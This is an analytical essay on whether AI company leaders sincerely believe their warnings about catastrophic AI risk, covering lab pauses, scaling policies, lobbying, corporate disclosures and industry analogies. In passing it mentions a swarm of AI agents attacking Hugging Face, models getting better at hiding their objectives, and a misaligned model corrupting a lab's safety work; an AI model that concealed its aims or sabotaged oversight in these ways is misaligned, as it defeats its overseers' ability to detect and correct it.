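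After a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Companies don't usually stop work on their most valuable product for show. But the pause can't have been both broad and long, because in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which people hailed as a "generational leap", and within days revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outsiders don't know which parts stopped or for how long, so they can't tell whether OpenAI made an expensive sacrifice or spent a few weeks on repairs that any company would make after a break-in.

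It is equally hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying a training run. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company had put off pretraining for the sake of security. That is a more significant step than delaying a release, because a model that hasn't been trained can't escape or help build its successor. But Anthropic hasn't said how long it waited, and it would have given up almost nothing by waiting two weeks if the schedule was already slipping.

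The sacrifice with the clearest consequences concerns a danger other than loss of control. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump responded by saying he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court largely sided with it in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, Nolan reports. Few companies would enter a dispute with their own government shortly before a share sale unless they were worried. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will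 make sacrifices to keep a principle about how people use AI, which makes it somewhat more believable that they would do the same over loss of control, though it isn't direct evidence that they would.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

From September 2023, Anthropic had the firmest promise of restraint in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has measures in place to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not keep similar commitments, but until it did, the promise limited the risk from its own models.

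On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

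Anthropic now binds itself to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, meaning roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

1. Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

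Neither condition for a delay seemed likely to be met in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had just announced that it had an "automated research intern" and a model stronger than any it had released, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was alone. Pachocki's essay that September hardly suggested that OpenAI had a strong argument for its own safety. The duty to delay lapses when several labs are close together and none of them is safe, which is the case that most people worry about. Anthropic does add that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and it revised the policy in April to make that clearer, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

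This matters more because the threshold may be close. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition requires AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, probably because of automated research, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate is more demanding than it sounds because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring two such gains, or 81-fold progress.

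Anthropic had also narrowed the definition in July, deciding that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company's argument is partly reasonable, since a steady trend is not an explosion. But a lab in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research, and Anthropic said in its prospectus that such dependence could allow a misaligned model to corrupt its safety work.

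The same revisions also tightened some things. Anthropic now has to publish risk reports, and outside reviewers of those reports may publish their disagreements. In late April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. It promises not to impose contracts that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, and the bluntness of Hubinger and Marks in September suggests that staff believe it. It also plans to log and monitor all critical AI development inside the company. (In July, on the other hand, it cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.)

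Under the revised policy, outsiders will learn more about the danger Anthropic thinks it is creating but have less assurance that the company will stop. This makes it harder to infer the company's beliefs from its conduct, because an unworried company would have had little reason to promise to stop, even if the promise included a way out.

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI made a similar change to its own framework, adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind instead strengthened its framework in at least one respect, updating it in February and September 2025 to cover more extreme risks, including "rogue AI", according to the Future of Life Institute.

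#### The report card

The institute published its latest grades in December 2025. It collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and eight independent experts assigned letter grades in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company received higher than a D in "existential safety", the area closest to the subject here.

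The ranking is plausible, and it roughly matches how much the companies' leaders talk about the danger, partly because one of the 35 indicators concerns what companies and their leaders say about extreme risks. A chief executive can therefore slightly improve his company's grade by talking more about those risks, without changing anything the company does. On that indicator, the institute notes that Anthropic and its leaders discuss extreme risks "regularly", while Meta's rarely do, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called such concerns "complete B.S." The results for separate areas are therefore more useful than the overall grade for comparing what companies say with what they do.

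The grades also predate most of the events of 2026, including Anthropic's new policy and the attack on Hugging Face. The institute is a campaigner, so its standard for a passing grade is stricter than the industry's. Its strictness lowers the grades more than it changes the companies' ranking.

### Lobbying

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments to soften it, got many of them, and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom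 vetoed it that September.

OpenAI argued that rules like those in SB 1047 should be federal. This is reasonable, since fifty different state laws would be a nuisance even to a company that wanted strict rules. But the argument looks weaker given Altman's "disastrous" remark to lawmakers in Washington eight months later. SB 1047 did not require licensing, which Altman had recommended in 2023, so OpenAI was opposing a milder measure than the one its chief executive had proposed.

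In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. The endorsement required little sacrifice because Anthropic already did most of what the law requires, though it annoyed people in the industry and the White House who wanted no state laws at all.

In September 2026, the same week as Pachocki's essay, New York state assembly member Alex Bores wrote that tech companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which he said had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

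Bores has a stake in this dispute. As a politician, he is best known for wanting rules on frontier AI, and he sponsored New York's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, a political committee funded partly by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, campaigned against him. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation isn't strictly OpenAI's conduct, but he is one of the leaders whose conduct is in question.

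OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged that "right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue". Bores had complained that OpenAI fought compulsory audits. OpenAI's reply doesn't answer him, because it offers a different measure that is voluntary, and companies can rewrite voluntary policies whenever they like, as Anthropic did in February.

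OpenAI could have given a better reply, which is that it wants audits everywhere and objects only to a patchwork of rules. In the same month, Chris Lehane called for mandatory national requirements that included independent assessment. The test of that position would be whether OpenAI lobbies for a specific federal bill that requires audits, and keeps lobbying for it when it looks likely to pass.

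#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying came under similar scrutiny a month later, on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

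Anthropic had publicly asked for "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The draft did contain such an authority, so it didn't contradict the public position outright, but the two still differed greatly on the burden of proof. Amodei had also held up the Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow, and under its system a manufacturer must show that an aircraft is safe before anyone flies in it. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that a model was dangerous.

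The most troublesome word in the draft is "imminent." A prosecutor might be able to show that a model is about to help somebody release a pathogen, but it would be much harder to show that a model which behaves well in every test is concealing its aims. Anthropic described that danger to investors ten days later, when it said its models had become better at hiding their objectives. This is the risk that most worries Anthropic's own alignment researchers, and the government would have had the most trouble acting against it under the draft.

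Anthropic had a decent reason to want a judge involved. It was fighting a government designation that a federal court had found to be retaliation for its views, so it would naturally hesitate to let officials ban its products on their own authority. It may also have drafted what it thought this Congress would pass. The federal bill it circulated was an opening position, and it did include some power to block models. The leak shows that Anthropic asked for less in private than its public language suggested, but not that it worked to prevent regulation, which is roughly what Bores accuses OpenAI of.

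### The world's largest companies

Most companies that will use AI have never warned anyone about it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined whether large listed companies acknowledge its risks at all. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on December 15, 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The team collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to flag passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A person then checked every classification.

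Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points. Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly named ones that could expose them to lawsuits or theft. Among the top 100, discrimination was the most common (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35) and fraud (29).

The researchers compared these answers with the judgments of 272 AI risk experts, whom they had surveyed for a companion study on which risks would do the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. The five that the experts considered most severe fared very differently:

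| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Estimate for the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 4% | 0.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |

Across all 24 risks, severity and acknowledgement were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). The 0.9% in the table comes from a single company in the random sample, which represents nine companies of its size, so the small figures are weak evidence individually.

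The paper's title implies more about companies' conduct than its method can show. The team found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation, a step taken to reduce a risk. But companies seldom gave enough detail to link a mitigation to a particular risk, so the team couldn't tell whether any of them were addressing the serious ones. Only 68 of the 100 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a specific risk.

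If a company's annual report doesn't mention AI risk, that is weak evidence that the company is indifferent to it. A bank may manage a risk without mentioning it, and a mining company has no obvious reason to discuss misaligned AI with shareholders. The team emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied, so the team probably missed some relevant documents. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent because neither had listed its shares by December 2025.

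The results are more informative for the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. When Saeri and colleagues coded company documents in early 2026, they found that eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, only two acknowledged misalignment, and none acknowledged competitive dynamics, the risk that a race to build AI could make it less safe. Alphabet had not acknowledged this risk even though its chief AI executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed a statement about extinction risk from AI in 2023.

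## Are the warnings sincere?

A company may spend and lobby as if little were at stake because its leaders think little is at stake. Coxon accused executives of being more frightened than they admit, but many critics say they believe less than they claim. According to these critics, leaders talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful or helps them win rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

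Some of these critics know the field very well. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman, told an Australian newspaper in 2023 that large firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because heavy regulation would hurt their competitors, Business Insider reported. That October Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. DailyAI reproduced his post. LeCun later said much the same about Anthropic, after it reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder. In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that the leaders who warn about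 AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the regulatory argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the history of Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it gave them the market. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from the rules those people demand. His firm, a16z, later wrote that the idealists "think they're protecting the public" while the opportunists "know they're protecting market share". On a podcast, Andreessen said big companies want "a government-protected cartel". When Fortune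 (2023) asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose certifying frontier models costs a hypothetical $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on this, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. A startup with $10 million in revenue would owe five times its revenue. Axios similarly noted in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

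Some critics argue that the warnings work as advertising. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of The Batch, Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, since anything that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. Serazio (2026) joked in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. On the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the fantasy of extinction also distracts people from the damage AI already does. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centers and AI weapons as the things it lets us ignore.

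The strongest version of this criticism doesn't require anyone to lie. Ng describes people who make a mild statement about danger, get some attention for it, say something stronger, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they've said. Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not". A company might employ hundreds of sincere people with different worries, and its leaders might talk mostly about the worries that happen to help the company. Every statement would be honest, but the public would still hear much more about extinction than it would if those warnings hurt business. This argument is harder to refute than the claim that Amodei is a fraud, and I suspect it is what the more careful critics mean.

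People who find the danger absurd are also more likely to believe the accusation that the warnings are insincere. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* illustrates the danger with a rough calculation. Ng gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems fail to catch it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. He called the numbers hypothetical and the assumptions debatable. One assumption is that the steps are nearly independent, but an AI clever enough to hide its goals from its makers would probably also be good at hiding them from other AI systems. Still, if the true risk is anywhere near that small, a chief executive's estimate of 25% needs explaining, and money is an obvious explanation.

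A technology leader's warning needs much less explaining if many people with nothing to sell agree with it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Ng himself granted in his statement that some people who promote such fears are sincere.

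### Did the warnings come before the companies?

Amodei's concern about AI risk clearly predates his work in the technology industry. Alexander found a 62-page record, dated October 27, 2013, of a debate about the risk from superintelligence. In it, Amodei argued over strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger. Amodei had no job in the industry at the time. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later.

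In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped competing AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. By Hedley's account, which Alexander quotes from the *New Yorker*, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Hedley's proposal looks a lot like what Amodei asked for in September 2026, first an agreement among companies and then one among governments. Amodei may have published then with his share sale in mind, but he can't have invented the idea for that purpose.

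Altman's record is more mixed. He published his blog post on the threat from superhuman AI in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, so he wasn't protecting a product. But he was already a startup investor, and within three months he was proposing a lab to Musk. His joke that June about great companies emerging before the end of the world suggests that he saw the danger and the business opportunity together from the beginning.

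That may be true of most of the founders. Garrison Lovely thinks they had long believed AI would matter enormously, with "nearly boundless upside and downside". Someone with that belief is unusually likely both to fear AI and to start an AI company. If so, an early warning shows that the fear didn't start as a sales technique, but not how strong it is now. People can keep repeating a warning for years after the fear behind it has weakened, especially if they have built a reputation on it.

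### Do the companies that gain most from hype warn most?

Lovely's main reply to the critics is that most of the industry does the opposite of what they describe. When he wrote *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* for Obsolete, about two years after ChatGPT's release, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Among those firms' current leaders, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders about astounding benefits and didn't mention extinction. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

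Nvidia is the hardest case for the advertising theory to explain. Its market value rose roughly eightfold in those two years, to $3.4 trillion, because AI companies were buying its chips. If fear sold AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more reason than almost anyone to spread it. Instead, he said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

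Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers for support. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He thought the warnings would hurt business, and although the account is secondhand, it is one of the few reports of a technology chief's private view on that question.

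Some people who play down the danger in public believe in it privately. Several sources said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and described superintelligence as the next step in evolution. If their accounts are accurate, he took the possibility of extinction seriously but wasn't very troubled by it.

All this weakens the advertising theory a lot but does less to weaken the regulatory one, which Lovely treats as part of the same story. Under strict rules on who may train or release powerful models, Nvidia would lose customers, and any company that gives its models away, as Meta long did, would be threatened. Labs that keep their models proprietary would suffer least. So if leaders were following their commercial interests, we'd expect roughly the division we see. Their fears fit this pattern too, since each leader is most afraid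 of something that a competitor's business model would bring about. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Huang and Zuckerberg as fearing that a few gatekeepers will control AI, and Amodei as fearing that dangerous abilities will spread too fast to contain.

The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, Ng describes himself as "strongly pro open source", and LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Dismissing what people say about AI risk because they have a financial interest would rule out nearly everyone on both sides.

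Lovely also argues against the regulatory theory by noting that OpenAI and Google fought California's SB 1047, which would have imposed real regulation. A cynic could reasonably reply that this bill wouldn't have helped them shut out small rivals. It exempted developers whose models cost less than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the big labs and spared most startups. Musk fits the regulatory theory worst, because he supported the bill even though his company xAI started late and had the most to fear from rules that favor incumbents.

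#### Does talk of extinction bring in money?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out the premises of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. They asked whether investment had risen, whether the talk caused the rise, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms.

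Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They offer a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT excited investors, the money sped up development, and faster development made more people worry. On the objection that such talk distracts from present harms, they point out that the extra money could just as well pay for work on those harms.

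Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown a causal link between founders' warnings and their companies' valuations, but nobody seems to have looked very hard. A proper test might compare what investors paid for similar companies whose founders did and didn't warn, or track share prices after a warning. Swoboda and colleagues did neither. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the group's reasoning without trusting its members.

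Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies' television commercials suggest that AI could organize a book club or help a child write a fan letter. Anthropic's prospectus for prospective investors was milder about extinction than its chief executive had been at conferences. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, the companies would presumably use them most with customers and investors.

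### What has warning cost them?

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon gave up unvested shares. These choices are good reasons to believe that Kokotajlo and Coxon are sincere, but poor evidence of whether their former employers are.

The chief executives appear to have given up much less. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth $1.75 trillion, after a year as one of the loudest voices warning of catastrophe, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. That day Amodei told CNBC that AI progress was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after years of driving at 60. Even the slower speed he suggested for Anthropic, perhaps 90 with the rest of its capacity used to build the model properly,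 would be 50% faster than before.

Anthropic's shares rose on November 30 after it announced that it was pausing the release of its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A pause that made the founders richer that day hardly counts as a costly signal, though they couldn't have been sure how investors would react. The rise also doesn't prove that caution is profitable, because it had many possible causes. For example, investors may have taken the pause as a hint that the model was impressive, or been relieved that the company had avoided a lawsuit. Altman probably gave up more by keeping OpenAI private. He called a listing "ill-advised" in September, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

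The warnings also do companies political harm, though nobody can measure how much. Sacks's attack shows that Anthropic's warnings irritated people in the White House who could hurt it. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a company trying to escape regulation would take a big risk by frightening voters and lawmakers, who might respond with more of it. Matt Stoller, a critic of monopolies, thinks the companies can manage that risk. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he argues that the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how they are governed.

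I think there is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, mostly because he was saying it in 2013. The evidence for Altman's sincerity is moderate. A milder accusation is that leaders emphasize the sincere fears that suit them, which is probably true to some extent of everybody in this argument.

### What bankers did with their own money

Researchers have sometimes managed to find out what insiders in other industries really believed. After the American housing crash of 2007 and 2008, many people assumed that the bankers who packaged mortgages into bonds had known the market was unsound and sold the bonds anyway. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the homes such bankers bought for themselves. What a banker tells customers or Congress may not reflect what he believes, but he is unlikely to buy an expensive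 house if he expects prices to crash soon.

The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage-bond business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010 in public property records. To see how similar people without inside knowledge had behaved, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. Both groups were well paid, and the analysts also worked in finance. Without these comparison groups, a banker buying a beach house in 2005 might only show that bankers had received large bonuses.

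Managers who foresaw the crash could have sold their homes in time, moved somewhere cheaper, or at least put off buying a second or larger home. Cheng, Raina and Xiong found no sign of any of this. On average, the managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom by buying second homes and trading up. They did so more aggressively than the comparison groups, especially in Southern California, where prices were most inflated. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers.

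So the average manager in the sample seems to have believed in the housing market. That doesn't clear everyone, because a manager might have known that particular loans were bad without expecting prices to collapse nationwide, and the study didn't cover the heads of the banks. People can also believe in a market because their salaries depend on it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that insiders always secretly know the truth. Huang may be as sincere about his 0% as those managers were about their second homes, but their bonds were risky despite their sincerity.

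### Oil and tobacco

The oil company ExxonMobil is different because its own scientists wrote down what they expected. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including research papers, internal reports and paid, editorial-style advertisements in the New York Times. They found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt.

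ExxonMobil objected that the study had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they merged only in 1999 and Mobil had placed most of the earlier advertisements. The objection was reasonable, because the gap could have been between one company's scientists and the other's publicists. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 by analyzing the companies separately, and concluded that each had misled the public.

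In 2023 the two of them and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which compared the temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened afterwards. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average the scientists had expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, while the company's advertising stressed uncertainty.

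Tobacco executives left an even plainer record. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that "nicotine is addictive". In 1994 the company's chief executive and six of his competitors testified under oath to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo became public that year, when somebody leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Prosecutors never charged the seven executives with perjury, because the executives had testified only about what they believed.

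Exxon and the tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that their own people had told them about. Several AI leaders have announced the danger themselves, before anyone subpoenaed them. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives have typically minimized the risks of their products, so these warnings are unusual, and they count in the AI leaders' favor. Smokers who trusted tobacco advertisements made decisions on false information, but lawmakers who have listened to Amodei since 2023 have had time to act and can't complain that he hid his fears from them.

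Warning the public excuses a leader less than it might seem, because telling people about a danger doesn't get their consent to it. A smoker who reads the warning on the packet can stop smoking, but a farmer in Peru can't opt out of an extinction that a company in San Francisco risks causing. An executive who has put the chance of disaster at 25% also can't claim he didn't know about the danger. We usually blame people more for risks they take knowingly, as when a driver speeds past a school he has noticed rather than one he missed.

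A company can also speak openly about a distant catastrophe while being secretive about recent events. According to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in July 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting officials to the risks of its technology. Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI acted more like the tobacco companies than his signature would suggest.

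The comparison with Exxon is also weak because the evidence differs. Exxon's scientists had a physical model and a warming forecast that others could check against measured temperatures thirty years later. As far as is known, nobody inside an AI lab has comparably strong evidence about extinction. If lawyers ever obtain all of Anthropic's internal messages, they will probably find many people disagreeing about their guesses.

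### Is there a similar test for AI leaders?

The mortgage study worked because the returns on the managers' private purchases depended on whether they were right about the market. A similar purchase is hard to find for extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings from a correct bet.

Altman's survival supplies are the best-known possible evidence that the warnings are sincere. He told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He was worried about a synthetic virus and nuclear war as well as AI, so the supplies don't show how much he feared AI in particular. In 2023 he said that none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that he was preparing for disasters he expected to survive.

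How much leaders save might be more revealing, because money put aside for old age is worth less to someone who doubts there will be one. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development halted, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money away for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. But he thinks disaster is very likely. A leader who puts the chance at 25% over ten years (Amodei gave no time span, so the ten years are an assumption) faces an annual risk of

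1 − 0.75^(1/10) ≈ 2.8%

Savings are a poor test of whether a technology leader believes his own warnings. A 2.8% annual risk of catastrophe would affect his savings much like a 2.8% annual fund fee. An ordinary employee might save a little less because of it, but a billionaire would hardly notice. If the billionaire also thinks AI could make everybody rich, he has a second reason to save less that is unrelated to fear. Having children is no better a test. Altman became a father in 2025, but plenty of people had children during the Cold War while thinking a nuclear war quite possible.

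Some personal decisions help show whether greed is behind the warnings. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so he had less to gain then from talking up its value than most chief executives would. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, that weakens the idea that they are frightening people to get rich. But they might want influence more than money, and they gain influence when the company sells shares to pay for more computers, however much they donate.

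Share trading should soon provide better data. Since Anthropic went public, its directors and senior officers have had to report their trades in its stock, normally within two business days. A single sale would be weak evidence, because founders with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it. Researchers would need a comparison group, perhaps founders of other large technology companies in the years after those companies went public. Cheng, Raina and Xiong also used a comparison group, but they had 400 managers to study rather than a handful of AI leaders. Comparing the retirement contributions of several thousand lab employees with those of equally well-paid engineers elsewhere would provide a much larger sample, though only the employers and their pension providers have those records.

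## Can someone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe have good reason to build AI?

A chief executive who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can build AI without being reckless or confused. Let r0 be the chance of catastrophe if his company stays out (the counterfactual risk), and r1 the chance if it joins. The 20% he gives in interviews is r1, because his company has already joined. Whether he should have joined depends on the difference between r1 and r0, which we can't calculate from r1 alone. If he thinks r0 is 25%, he believes his company removes a fifth of the danger. But if he thinks r0 is 15%, he believes his company increases the danger by a third, and he needs some other reason to build.

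### "Somebody will build it anyway"

Scher and colleagues note that Altman's 2015 email to Musk started from the belief that nobody could stop AI, and that Musk has indicated he joined the race for much the same reason. By itself, this belief shows only that r0 is above zero. You don't have a reason to rob a bank just because somebody else would rob it. The defence also needs the claim that things go better with this company in the race than without it.

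If a single company stopped building AI, others would quite plausibly build it anyway. Amodei says American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the others would soon reach the point where that company stopped. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that even if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

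For the other part, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to its rivals. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way could leave the world safer than if it had never existed. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So r1 is below r0 only if the good example removes more risk than the acceleration adds, and nobody has measured either effect.

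Mowshowitz criticizes this trade in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence induces others to race too, and he considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. This is a good objection, because a lab that deliberately stayed a little behind might keep much of its influence on safety and speed up its rivals less. Amodei replies that the influence is weaker from second place, but he doesn't say how much weaker.

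### Five sincere founders

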